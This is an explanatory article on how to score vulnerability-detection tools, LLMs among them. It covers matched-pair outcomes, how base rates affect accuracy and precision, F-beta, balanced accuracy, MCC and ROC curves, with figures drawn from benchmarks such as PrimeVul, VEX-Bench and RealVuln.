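AWS tested models in a single pass, and one objection is that serious security reviews aren't done that way. AWS acknowledges that it didn't measure agents, which can open other files, look up how a library behaves and try an attack, and it invites their makers to use the benchmark. But it gives two reasons to doubt that agents would do better. First, agents have proved effective mostly on offensive tasks, where a working attack confirms success, and no comparable test can confirm that code is safe. Second, an agent relies on its underlying model's understanding, so if the model can't tell an effective protection from an ineffective one, extra steps only repeat the same judgement.

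A failed attack doesn't prove that code is safe, but an agent can avoid false alarms without proving safety if it reports a flaw only when an attack works. Dolan-Gavitt (2025) recommended this approach in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference. Asking an LLM whether a flaw is real gave very high false positive rates, so Dolan-Gavitt had the LLM supply evidence and checked it with non-AI code. A system built this way doesn't report real flaws that it fails to trigger.

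Tools can add more than the second point implies. An agent that runs the suspicious database query with hostile input gets information it couldn't get by thinking about the code again. How much this helps depends on the tools. In SastBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a Matthews coefficient of 0.072 when given only the flagged lines and 0.084 when it could also browse the repository, a negligible gain, measured in a single run. Those agents could read and search files but, in the standard set-up, couldn't run the program.

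### Scoring both halves of a pair

A benchmark built from matched pairs can count each function separately, or it can score the pair as a unit. Ding and colleagues defined four outcomes:

| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | Flagged | Passed |
| Both called vulnerable | Flagged | Flagged |
| Both called safe | Passed | Passed |
| Reversed | Passed | Flagged |

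Let C, V, S and X be the shares of pairs with these outcomes, in the order of the table. They add up to 1, and the usual rates follow from them:

- Recall = C + V
- False positive rate = V + X
- One minus the false positive rate = C + S
- Accuracy = C + (V + S) / 2

Since V and S can't be negative, C can't exceed recall or one minus the false positive rate. A detector with 90% recall and a 60% false positive rate therefore gets at most 40% of pairs right, although its accuracy is 65%. A detector that calls everything vulnerable has perfect recall and 50% accuracy but gets no pairs right, because V is 100%. The crude detector that flags memory writes in loops would get about the same result on flaws like the one in the resizing function.

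A detector that flips a fair coin for each function labels both versions correctly in ½ × ½ = 25% of pairs on average, which is the most that random guessing can achieve. One that flags functions at random with probability q gets q(1 − q) of pairs right, or 9% if it flags 90% of functions. A score below 25% can therefore come from a strong leaning towards one answer, and a detector that always gives both versions the same answer scores zero.

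Subtracting the second line of the list from the first gives another useful result:

Recall − false positive rate = C − X

A detector that guesses at random will, on average, label as many pairs correctly (C) as in reverse (X), however often it guesses "vulnerable". The gap between C and X therefore shows whether a detector can tell the two versions apart, and C shows how often it labels both correctly.

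### What the 2024 pair results showed

The pairs in PrimeVul share at least 80% of their text. Ding and colleagues tested their five fine-tuned models on the 564 test pairs, along with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A selection of the results, in per cent of pairs:

| Detector | Both right | Both called vulnerable | Both called safe | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder, fine-tuned | 1.6 | 12.1 | 85.1 | 1.2 |
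| StarCoder2, fine-tuned | 2.3 | 8.2 | 88.3 | 1.2 |
| CodeGen2.5, fine-tuned | 3.0 | 10.8 | 84.2 | 2.0 |
| GPT-3.5, step-by-step reasoning | 6.2 | 4.8 | 83.5 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4, two worked examples | 5.1 | 71.6 | 21.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | 12.9 | 54.3 | 24.5 | 8.3 |
| Random guessing | 22.7 | 26.2 | 26.4 | 24.7 |

The fine-tuned models had trained on a dataset in which only about 3% of functions were vulnerable, and they labelled nearly every function safe. StarCoder2 flagged 10.5% of the vulnerable versions, so it got at most 10.5% of pairs right. When the researchers trained and tested the same five models on Big-Vul, which has many wrong labels and duplicates, the models got between 23% and 41% of pairs right.

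Ding and colleagues concluded that even GPT-4 was no better than random guessing, and by the share of pairs right, it was worse. But the last column suggests that GPT-4 did notice some of the fixes. With step-by-step reasoning, it got 73 pairs right and reversed 47. If it had been unable to tell the versions apart, the two numbers should have been about equal, and chance would produce a split this uneven only about 2% of the time. GPT-4 gave the same answer to both versions in 79% of pairs, which makes it nearly useless for the task but isn't the same as guessing. GPT-3.5 with the same kind of prompt got 35 right and reversed 31, which is consistent with guessing.

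None of these models is newer than early 2024. They also classified each function alone, which Ding and colleagues themselves said may be impossible to do correctly.

### Pairs with the surrounding code

A year later, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that built CleanVul, disputed the verdict in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*. They assembled 2,000 pairs of vulnerable and patched programs covering 99 CWE types and tested 13 models with 7 billion to 671 billion parameters. They also gave the models related code, such as the functions that the tested code calls and the types it uses.

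One of their examples shows why this matters. A function stores a message's length in a variable that is too small for long messages, so it reserves too little memory and writes past the end. The patch uses a larger variable. GPT-4o, which was given only the patched function, still called it vulnerable because the request for memory might fail and return nothing. Its answer was reasonable given the code it had, but in the real program, code in another function stops execution before a failed request can do any harm.

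With the added context, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 67% accuracy. Li and colleagues report that precision was close to 80% and that models flagged only about 10% of the patched programs as vulnerable. Only about 9.5% of the false alarms occurred because the model missed the patch. In most of the rest, the model wrongly classified the patch as incomplete.

The scoring also changed. A second LLM read each model's explanation and checked whether it identified the known flaw, so a correct "vulnerable" for the wrong reason no longer earned credit. On patched code, the judge checked whether the explanation claimed that the repaired flaw was still active. The 10% therefore isn't comparable with GPT-4's 63% false positive rate on PrimeVul, which counted every alarm, whatever the reason. The pairs and models also differed, so comparing the studies can't show how much of the improvement came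 from context.

If the three figures describe the same model, they imply a recall of about 44%. By the formulas above, DeepSeek-R1 would then have got between 34% and 44% of pairs right. Guessing could not achieve that, so the verdict that it performs near randomly doesn't hold for this test, though the model missed more than half of the flaws.

The Deception Benchmark's code-level twins would allow a newer comparison, but AWS published no pair scores. If the models had the same error rates on the twins as on the whole scored set, GPT-5.6 Sol would have gotten at most 7.5% of pairs right with the direct prompt, and Mistral Large at most 1%. Claude Opus 5 would have gotten between 58% and 75% right with the proof-of-exploit prompt.

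## How the ratio of positives to negatives changes a score

A set of matched pairs is half vulnerable by design. VEX-Bench is 29.3% affected, and PrimeVul's full test set is 2.7% vulnerable. These base rates result from how each benchmark's makers gathered their cases. A detector could flag the same share of vulnerable code and the same share of safe code on all three and still get a different accuracy and precision on each.

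### The formulas

Let p be the base rate, R the detector's recall and F its false positive rate. Out of N cases, pN are positives, and the detector correctly flags a share R of them. The other (1 − p)N are negatives, and it correctly passes a share 1 − F of them. Adding the right answers and dividing by N gives:

Accuracy = pR + (1 − p)(1 − F)

Precision looks only at the flagged cases, which consist of pRN true alarms and (1 − p)FN false ones:

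Precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

Putting precision and recall into the definition of F1 and simplifying gives:

F1 = 2pR / (p + pR + (1 − p)F)

The invented detector in the four-cell table had a recall of 75% and a false positive rate of 12.5% on a set that was 20% vulnerable. If those two rates stay fixed and only p changes, the other scores move like this:

| Base rate | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
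|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81.3% | 85.7% | 80.0% |
| 20% | 85.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| 3% | 87.1% | 15.7% | 25.9% |
| 0.2% | 87.5% | 1.2% | 2.3% |

Accuracy rises slightly while precision falls sharply. Accuracy is a weighted average of recall (R) and 1 − F, where F is the false positive rate, so it approaches 1 − F, which is 87.5% here, as positives become rare. If a detector's recall equalled 1 − F, its accuracy would not change.

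The fall in precision is easier to follow as the ratio of true alarms to false ones, which equals p/(1 − p) × R/F. For this detector R/F is 6, so on a balanced set it raises six true alarms for each false one. At a base rate of 3%, there are about 32 safe functions for every vulnerable one, and the ratio drops to one true alarm for about five false ones.

### Scores that take no skill

In VEX-Bench, the correct answer is "not affected" in 53 of the 75 cases, so a program that always gave that answer would have an accuracy of 70.7%. MiniMax-M2.7, the weakest of the nine agents that Shi and colleagues tested, scored 71.1%.

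MiniMax performed better than its accuracy suggests. Its recall and precision imply that it found 12 of the 22 affected cases and wrongly flagged about 4 unaffected ones. But its accuracy implies nearly 12 errors on the unaffected cases, so 7 or 8 of those errors must be runs that ended without a usable answer. If those runs had counted as "not affected", its accuracy would have been about 81%.

F1 also has a trivial baseline. Answering "affected" every time gives perfect recall and 29.3% precision, for an F1 of 45.4%. Both dependency scanners that Shi and colleagues ran on the full benchmark scored lower, OSV-Scanner at 40.5% and Trivy at 36.1%. Their precision was 27.4% and 26.0%, slightly below the base rate, so the cases they flagged were no more likely to be affected than the average case in the set. This is partly due to how the cases were selected. Most of the projects include the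 flawed version of the library, so a tool that matches versions has little basis for distinguishing affected projects from unaffected ones.

On PrimeVul, always answering "safe" is right 97.3% of the time. The five models that Ding and colleagues trained on the dataset all had lower accuracy, between 96.7% and 97.0%. One of them, UniXcoder, had reached 97.3% accuracy and an F1 of 1.9% on the same test when trained on Big-Vul. Training it on PrimeVul raised F1 to 21.4% but lowered accuracy to 96.9%, because the additional false alarms outnumbered the additional flaws it found.

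The ratio also affects scores on scanner alerts. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 433 alarms that an in-house static analyser had raised on advertising software at the Chinese company Tencent. Reviewers had found 105 of them to be real bugs. The LineVul detector dismissed every alarm and got 76% accuracy, while four LLMs with a basic prompt got only 40% to 55%, although they recognised between 62% and 84% of the real bugs. F1 gives LineVul a zero, but it is too generous to a detector that accepts every alarm. Calling all 433 alarms real would give an F1 of 39%, and the four LLMs scored between 39% and 41%. LLM4PFA, which combines an LLM with static analysis of the paths through the code, reached 83% to 86%, so the benchmark can distinguish a good method from a bad one once the baseline is known.

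The extreme case is a test set with no negatives. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) evaluates models only on vulnerable functions and notes that accuracy therefore equals recall and precision is always 100%. A model that labeled every function vulnerable would score 100% on all three metrics.

### GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6

The counts given earlier for the two best agents on VEX-Bench can be derived from their published scores. GPT-5.5 had a recall of 72.7%, which is 16 of the 22 affected cases. Its accuracy was 89.3%, which is 67 of all 75 cases. It therefore got 51 of the 53 unaffected cases right and raised false alarms on the other 2. The same steps give the counts for Claude Opus 4.6, which include fractions because its scores are averaged over three runs.

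| Average per run | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Affected, flagged | 16 | 19.3 |
| Affected, missed | 6 | 2.7 |
| Not affected, flagged | 2 | 6 |
| Not affected, passed | 51 | 47 |
| Accuracy | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| F1 | 79.9% | 81.6% |

GPT-5.5's accuracy is 7.5 percentage points higher than Opus's on unaffected cases, but 15.2 points lower on affected ones. If p is the share of cases that are affected, GPT-5.5's lead in overall accuracy is 7.5(1 − p) − 15.2p points, which reaches zero when p is about 33%. The two would have tied if the benchmark had contained 25 affected cases instead of 22. If half the cases were affected, Opus would lead by almost four points.

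The F1 ranking also depends on p, but it switches at about 25%. GPT-5.5 leads on both scores if fewer than a quarter of the cases are affected, and Opus leads on both if more than a third are. VEX-Bench, at 29.3%, falls in the narrow range where each model leads on one score.

These results don't settle which agent is better, because the gap in accuracy is 0.9 points, while the standard deviation across the three runs was 4.0 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.0 for Opus. One more false alarm per run from GPT-5.5 would have moved the accuracy crossover down to 27% and put Opus ahead at the benchmark's actual ratio of positives to negatives.

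### The base-rate fallacy

The argument that a detector's alarms are unreliable when the events it looks for are rare entered computer security through intrusion detection, which searches a system's logs for signs of attack. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), an expanded version of a 1999 conference paper, makes this argument. The base-rate fallacy is judging what a test result means without considering how common the condition is.

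Axelsson's first example is a medical test that gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. One person in 10,000 has the disease. Out of a million people, 100 are sick and 99 of them test positive. But 9,999 healthy people also test positive, so someone with a positive result has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

The second example is a small computer site that produces a million log records a day. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, which makes the base rate 0.002%. If the system caught all 20 of those records and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of the other records, about two thirds of its alarms would be genuine. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Recall matters much less. At the lower false alarm rate, cutting recall from 100% to 70% reduces the genuine share from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded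 that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for these systems.

Axelsson assumed both the figures for the site and the level of false alarms that staff would tolerate. He found no experiments on this tolerance in intrusion detection, so he drew on studies of people who run power stations and factories. Those studies suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false.

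Vulnerable functions are much less rare than intrusive log records, so the effect is milder for code. Code also persists from one scan to the next, so a team that has dismissed a false alarm can record the decision and skip that alarm next time, while a log brings a million new records every day. But the formula is the same, and Ding and colleagues relied on it when they argued in 2024 that accuracy is the wrong measure for vulnerability detection.

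### Measured base rates

How rare are real positives? The answer depends first on what one case is.

For functions, the most direct attempt is Real-Vul, a dataset built from entire codebases by Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024) in *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets*. They took the ten projects with the largest number of vulnerable functions in Big-Vul and added all the remaining functions from each project. They call the added functions "uncertain" because some may contain unreported flaws. About 2% of the functions across the ten projects are vulnerable, but the share ranges from 1.1% in QEMU to 27% in JasPer, a small image library.

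That 2% could be too high, because it counts flaws that developers fixed over many years, fewer of which were present at any one time, and because many of Big-Vul's labels are wrong. It could also be too low, because it leaves out undiscovered flaws. Real-Vul's test set, which holds only the most recent fifth of the fixes, has 1,110 vulnerable functions and 913,249 uncertain ones, a base rate of 0.12%. This rate may be too low, because the test set has more than three times as many functions as the listed sizes of the ten projects add up to.

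*An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists nine collections of C functions. One covers the messaging program Pidgin and has 29 vulnerable functions and 8,612 secure ones. Even for the same program, the base rate depends heavily on who collected the functions. In Devign, 51% of the functions from the video library FFmpeg are vulnerable, compared with 3.7% in another of the nine collections and 1.2% in Real-Vul.

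Alerts have much higher base rates, because a tool has already picked out the suspicious cases. In the Tencent data, 24% of the alarms were real, ranging from 12% for division by zero to 41% for out-of-bounds access. The overall rate was higher than in the company's daily work because the researchers left out many false alarms whose surrounding code was missing or incomplete. With those included, fewer than 10% were real.

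Dependency alerts vary even more. Zhou and colleagues confirmed 9 of 113 alerts, all from 4 of their 16 repositories. In *CAPE*, Podder, Koscinski and Ray (2026) analysed 6,138 alerts from 30 open-source projects for building or running AI agents. Their tool found no path from the application to the vulnerable code for 43.3% of the alerts overall, and for 76.1% in one project. The remaining 56.7% overall were reachable, but the exploitable share must be lower because an attacker needs more than a path to the flaw.

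For whole projects, the lowest figure is the 1.2% that Mir and colleagues found among Maven packages with a vulnerable dependency. About a third of the three million packages they studied had such a dependency, so the share among all packages is roughly 0.4%.

| One case is | Source | Positives | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A function in Chromium | Chakraborty and colleagues | 3,137 of 153,057 | 2.0% |
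| A function in the Linux kernel | Chakraborty and colleagues | 1,477 of 91,392 | 1.6% |
| A function in Pidgin | Guo and colleagues | 29 of 8,641 | 0.3% |
| A static analyser's alarm | Du and colleagues | 105 of 433 | 24% |
| A dependency alert, confirmed by hand | Zhou and colleagues | 9 of 113 | 8% |
| A dependency alert, reachable | Podder and colleagues | about 3,480 of 6,138 | 57% |
| A project with a vulnerable dependency, reachable | Mir and colleagues | about 13,000 of 1.1 million | 1.2% |

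The base rate is a few per cent or less for a detector that reads every function in a codebase. For one that sorts alerts, it may be anything from a few per cent to about half.

### Converting a score to another base rate

About 52% of the samples in the Deception Benchmark are vulnerable. With the direct prompt, Claude Opus 5 had a recall of 94.8%, a false positive rate of 41.5% and a precision of about 71%. If the same rates applied to 1,000 functions of which 3% were vulnerable, roughly the share in PrimeVul, the model would flag about 28 of the 30 vulnerable functions and 403 of the 970 safe ones. Only 28 of the 431 flagged functions would be vulnerable, a precision of about 6.5%.

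The table repeats the calculation for some of the other configurations that AWS tested.

| Configuration | Accuracy at 52% | Precision at 52% | Accuracy at 3% | Precision at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, direct | 77% | 71% | 60% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, proof of exploit | 79% | 78% | 75% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4, proof of exploit | 78% | 88% | 89% | 17% |
| Mistral Large, direct | 52% | 52% | 4% | 3% |
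| Always "safe" | 48% | – | 97% | – |

Three configurations whose accuracies on the benchmark are within two points of each other end up almost 30 points apart when the ratio of positives to negatives changes. All three would then be less accurate than a program that never flags anything.

AWS's requirement for production use, that both error rates be below 10%, would not be enough at this base rate. A model with both error rates at 10% would have a precision of 22%. A detector with Opus 5's recall would need a false positive rate of at most 2.9% for at least half of its alarms to be real.

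These figures show how sensitive precision is to the base rate. They don't predict how the models would do on a real codebase, because the false positive rates come from decoys. Suppose instead that only 5% of a project's safe functions are as misleading as those decoys, and that Opus 5 flags 1% of the rest. Its overall false positive rate would be 0.05 × 41.5% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 3%, and its precision at the same base rate would be 49% instead of 7%. The 5% and the 1% are moderate guesses, because nobody has measured either.

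Any such conversion assumes that R and F stay the same when p changes. This holds if the vulnerable code in practice has the same mix of cases as the vulnerable code in the benchmark, and the same is true of the safe code. It fails when either mix changes, because both rates are averages over easy and hard cases. For example, StarCoder2 flagged about 0.6% of all the safe functions in PrimeVul's full test set but 9.4% of the repaired ones, so its false positive rate depends on which safe functions it is tested on.

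Real-Vul can be used to test the assumption. Chakraborty and colleagues first reproduced LineVul's results on Big-Vul and got 84% recall, 96% precision and 96% accuracy. These scores imply a false positive rate of about 0.9%. The formula predicts that precision would fall to about 10% at the 0.12% base rate of Real-Vul's test set. When they ran the same trained model on that test set, its precision was 1%, and it raised 114,629 false alarms, about 12% of the uncertain functions. The change in base rate accounts for the fall from 96% to 10%, and the different code accounts for the further fall to 1%. Some of the alarms counted as false may have been real flaws that nobody had reported.

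The formula would probably convert the Tencent results poorly too. LLM4PFA, using Claude Opus 4, had 83% precision on a set of alarms of which 24% were real. The company says the real share would exceed 10% only after discarding cases, and at 10% the formula gives a precision of about 62%. But the discarded alarms lacked context, which would presumably make them harder for a method that follows paths through the code.

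Some studies change the ratio inside the benchmark instead. *Devign* tested its detector on a random sample in which 10% of the functions were vulnerable, and *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (2020) objected that such an imbalance is artificial. The formulas support the objection, because drawing fewer positives from the same pool leaves R and F unchanged apart from chance, so the new scores could have been calculated without another test.

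*Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025) also adds safe functions that no commit had changed. Its imbalanced test set has 1,019 vulnerable functions and 5,032 safe ones. The added functions provide new information about ordinary code, but they change both the ratio and the kind of safe code, so either change could explain a difference from the balanced results. The set is 17% vulnerable, which is still far from the rates measured on whole codebases.

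### What balanced test sets do well

A 50% base rate is often a sensible way to spend a labelling budget, even though it is unrealistic. Suppose a team testing the invented detector can afford to label 1,000 functions. If 3% are vulnerable, as in real code, the team has 30 positives, and the 95% margin of error on a recall of 75% is about 15 points either way. With 500 positives, the margin is about 4 points. The false positive rate becomes slightly less certain, with its margin rising from 2.1 points to 2.9.

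A balanced set measures recall well, and it measures the false positive rate well enough if that rate is fairly high. Its accuracy and precision figures are for code that is half vulnerable, so readers have to recalculate them for any other ratio. AWS publishes both error rates for every configuration, which makes this possible. Accuracy on a balanced set is not enough by itself, because 80% could mean that a detector finds 60% of flaws with no false alarms, or that it finds all of them but flags 40% of the safe code.

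Balanced test sets work less well for detectors with very low false positive rates. If the true rate is 0.5%, 500 safe functions will produce two or three false alarms on average, and the estimated rate could easily be off by a factor of two. Precision at low base rates depends heavily on this rate. GPT-5.5's 2 false alarms in 53 cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 13%. At the 8% base rate that Zhou and colleagues found, its precision could be anywhere from 33% to 93%. For such a detector, it is better to test on as many positives as the team can find and many more negatives, then recalculate precision for the real base rate.

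### Imbalance in training is a separate problem

The ratio in the test set changes a finished detector's score, while the ratio in the training set changes the detector's R and F. Standard training minimises the average error over all examples. With 297 secure functions for each vulnerable one, as in the Pidgin data, a model can get a low average error by learning to label nearly every function secure.

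Guo and colleagues compared seven remedies for class imbalance on their nine datasets. Some change the training data, for instance by discarding secure functions at random or repeating vulnerable ones. Others change how training counts errors, by averaging the error over each class separately or by giving extra weight to hard-to-classify examples. One leaves training unchanged and adjusts the score at which the model labels a function vulnerable. None was consistently best. Repeating vulnerable functions tended to improve F1, weighting by class helped recall, and weighting hard examples helped precision.

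The reasons for balancing the training data don't justify balancing the test set. *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network* (2026) discards safe functions from its training data but keeps the imbalance in its test data, because only a minority of real functions are vulnerable.

Chakraborty and colleagues did the same with LineVul. Trained on Real-Vul's imbalanced data, it had 99% accuracy but found no vulnerable functions, which shows how little accuracy can reveal about a detector's ability to find them. Trained on equal numbers of vulnerable and uncertain functions and run on the same test set, it had 99% recall, 11% precision and 99% accuracy. This second result needs to be replicated because the paper also reports an area under the curve of 51.4% for it. That score measures how well a detector ranks vulnerable code above safe code, and guessing would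 give 50%, so 51.4% is incompatible with such high recall and so few false alarms.

Rebalancing can also make a model more likely to flag code without making it better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. Ding and colleagues raised the training penalty for errors on vulnerable functions by factors of 5 to 40. UniXcoder's F1 improved a little, but the model labeled both functions vulnerable in 18% to 26% of matched pairs, up from 12%. When they capped its false positive rate at 0.5%, it still missed about 90% of the flaws.

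A model trained on balanced data gives probabilities that suit balanced data. Suppose it gives a function a 90% chance of being vulnerable, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 3% of functions are vulnerable, those odds have to be multiplied by 3/97, which lowers the chance to about 22%, even if the model was perfectly calibrated in training.

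## Measures suited to rare vulnerabilities

After its audit, *VulValidate* merged the corrected versions of Big-Vul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul into one benchmark of 537,591 functions, of which 15,890 (2.96%) are vulnerable. A program that always answers "not vulnerable" would be 97.04% accurate on this benchmark, while CodeT5, a small pretrained code model and the strongest of the five detectors tested, is 96.25% accurate.

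The five detectors ran on a tenth of the benchmark. The published scores of CodeT5 and LineVul imply that about 3.4% of those test functions were vulnerable, so always answering "not vulnerable" would score 96.6% accuracy, still higher than all five detectors. A detector is more accurate than one that never flags anything only if its precision is above 50%, because each correct alarm adds a right answer and each false alarm removes one.

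The table gives results for the same five detectors on other measures. The F3 and balanced accuracy columns are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | F3 | Balanced accuracy | MCC | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 96.3% | 44.7% | 39.7% | 42.0% | 40% | 69% | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| LineVul | 96.5% | 48.9% | 16.9% | 25.1% | 18% | 58% | 0.27 | 0.84 |
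| Devign | 94.6% | 24.5% | 24.0% | 24.3% | 24% | 61% | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| ReVeal | 93.4% | 18.4% | 24.2% | 20.9% | 23% | 60% | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| DeepDFA | 92.4% | 15.6% | 25.4% | 19.4% | 24% | 60% | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| Always "vulnerable" | 3.4% | 3.4% | 100% | 6.6% | 26% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always "not vulnerable" | 96.6% | – | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |

Devign, ReVeal and DeepDFA work on graphs of the code and skip functions their software can't convert, so their test sets differ slightly from those of the other two.

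### Precision and recall

Of 10,000 test functions, about 343 are vulnerable. CodeT5 finds 136 of them, misses 207 and wrongly flags 168 safe functions. Precision (136 / 304) is the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, and recall (136 / 343) is the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags. Together, they cover most of what a user needs to know about a detector at one setting. Neither includes the 9,489 safe functions that CodeT5 correctly passes.

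Precision and recall together don't always show which detector is better. LineVul has slightly higher precision than CodeT5 but less than half the recall. Some of the recall gap may come from how the thresholds were set. Both models score each function and flag it if the score is above a threshold. VulValidate chose CodeT5's threshold on separate validation data but left LineVul's at 0.5. A lower threshold would have raised LineVul's recall but somewhat reduced its precision.

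At a base rate of 0.1%, with the same recall and false positive rate (1.7%), CodeT5's precision would be only about 2%.

### F-scores, and why RealVuln uses F3

F1 weights precision (P) and recall (R) equally. Its general form, F-beta, lets the user choose the weight:

Fβ = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

The formula is easier to interpret when written with counts:

Fβ = (1 + β²)TP / [(1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP]

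TP, FN and FP are the numbers of true positives, false negatives and false positives. In the Fβ score, a missed flaw counts β² times as much as a false alarm, so the two count equally in F1, while a missed flaw counts four times as much in F2 and nine times as much in F3.

F1 weights precision and recall equally, and Ding and colleagues object that this hides the trade-off between false alarms and missed flaws. Since most code is safe, they consider excessive false alarms the critical problem, and a tool with a high F1 may still raise too many. Pellew and Raza object to the equal weighting because they consider missed flaws worse. They argue that an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed, and that a missed flaw can lead to a breach while a false alarm takes up some of an analyst's time. They therefore rank scanners on RealVuln by F3, which gives recall more weight than precision.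 They reject the Matthews correlation coefficient because it doesn't let an evaluator favor recall.

The choice between F1 and F3 changes which detector ranks first. Kolega.Dev, the scanner that Pellew and Raza sell, has 81% recall and 39% precision, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 has 50% recall and 79% precision. On F3, Kolega.Dev leads Sonnet by 73.0 to 51.7. On F1, Sonnet leads by 60.9 to 52.4, and Kolega.Dev comes sixth. Pellew and Raza publish all of these scores. Kolega.Dev's lead on F3 doesn't depend on an extreme weight, since it moves ahead of Sonnet once a missed flaw counts about 1.7 times as much as a false alarm.

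The F3 ranking depends on how common flaws are. RealVuln's teaching applications contain 676 flaws in roughly 20,000 lines, or about one in every 30 lines, so a scanner that flags a great deal will often be right. If Sonnet and Kolega.Dev each kept the same recall and the same rate of false alarms per line, Sonnet would overtake Kolega.Dev on F3 once flaws were a little over five times rarer. Flaws would still be far more common than in ordinary software.

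When vulnerabilities are rare, a useless detector can outscore real ones on F3. Flagging every function in the merged benchmark's test set gives an F3 of 26%, higher than four of the five real detectors. LineVul ranks second of the five on F1 but last on F3.

If a scanner returns nothing for a repository, RealVuln's headline score counts every flaw there as missed. Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 19 of the 26 repositories, which lowered its recall to 46%. The rule is reasonable for someone buying a scanner today, but it mixes reliability with the ability to find flaws.

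### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares that a detector gets right among vulnerable and among safe cases:

Balanced accuracy = (R + 1 − F) / 2

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall, R, and 1 − F, where F is the false positive rate. A detector that always gives the same answer scores 50% at any base rate, which is no better than guessing. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) lists balanced accuracy as comparable across datasets. The comparison is fair only if the safe code is equally difficult in both datasets. Youden's J, R − F, contains the same information on a different scale.

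The measure's weakness is that it treats one percentage point of recall as equal to one point of false positive rate. Among 10,000 functions in the merged benchmark, a point of recall corresponds to about 3 detected flaws, while a point of false positive rate corresponds to about 97 false alarms. CodeT5's score of 69% looks respectable only because its false positive rate of 1.7% looks small.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

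The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how strongly the detector's answers correlate with the labels. It uses all four cells of the confusion matrix, including the true negatives (TN):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 for a perfect detector, 0 for guessing and −1 for a detector that is always wrong. CodeT5's counts give 0.40. If a detector always gives the same answer, the formula divides zero by zero, and by convention the result is 0.

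*The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) makes the best-known case for MCC. In one example, 91 of 100 patients are ill, and a classifier labels 90 of the ill patients and all 9 healthy ones as ill. Its accuracy is 90% and its F1 is 95%, but its MCC is −0.03, which correctly reflects its failure to identify any of the healthy patients. Chicco and Jurman conclude that all scientific fields should prefer MCC for binary classification.

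In that example, however, the large majority of cases are positive. Chicco and Jurman also give two examples in which about a tenth of the cases are positive, and F1 and MCC are low in both. This is because MCC approaches √(PR), the geometric mean of precision and recall, as the number of true negatives grows without limit, and F1 is their harmonic mean. For CodeT5, both means are 42%. On the merged benchmark, F1 and MCC rank the five detectors in the same order.

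*Assessing Software Defection Prediction Performance* (2020) found a similar pattern in studies that predict which parts of a program contain bugs. It favours MCC and calls F1 biased, but the two measures seemed more likely to disagree about which of two methods was better when close to half of the components were defective. MCC is therefore most useful on balanced benchmarks. For example, Mistral Large flagged nearly everything on AWS's Deception Benchmark under the direct prompt, which gives an F1 of about 69% but an MCC of about 0.07.

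Critics mostly object that MCC depends on the base rate. *Mind your prevalence!* describes a model whose recall rises from 68% to 71% and specificity from 85% to 89% when it is applied only to the kinds of case it was built for. Its MCC nevertheless falls from 0.520 to 0.377, because positives make up 90% of those cases instead of 60%. If CodeT5's recall and false positive rate stayed fixed, its MCC would be 0.47 on a balanced set and 0.09 on a set where 0.1% of functions were vulnerable. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) adds that errors in the reference labels also distort MCC.

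Precision and F1 also depend on the base rate, and arguably a summary score should fall when most alarms become false. MCC's dependence on the base rate rules out only comparisons between benchmarks with different shares of positives. A harder problem is that a security team can't tell from an MCC of 0.40 how many alarms to expect or how many flaws will get through.

### Areas under curves

All the measures so far describe a detector at one threshold. If the detector gives each function a score, a researcher can plot its results at every threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate, and the precision–recall curve plots precision against recall. The area under either curve summarises how well the detector ranks functions across all thresholds.

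The ROC area is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable function gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Even at CodeT5's high value of 0.91, an average of 8.75% of the safe functions score higher than a given vulnerable one. In the earlier example, with 9,657 safe functions, somebody reading down CodeT5's list would pass about 845 of them on average before reaching a given vulnerable function.

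Much of the area also comes from thresholds that nobody would use. At a false positive rate of 10%, even a detector that caught every flaw would have only 26% precision on this benchmark, and nine tenths of the curve's width lies beyond that point. A detector with a lower ROC area can also perform better at the chosen threshold. Devign, a graph-based detector, has the lowest ROC area of the five but better precision, F1 and MCC than ReVeal and DeepDFA, which are also graph-based.

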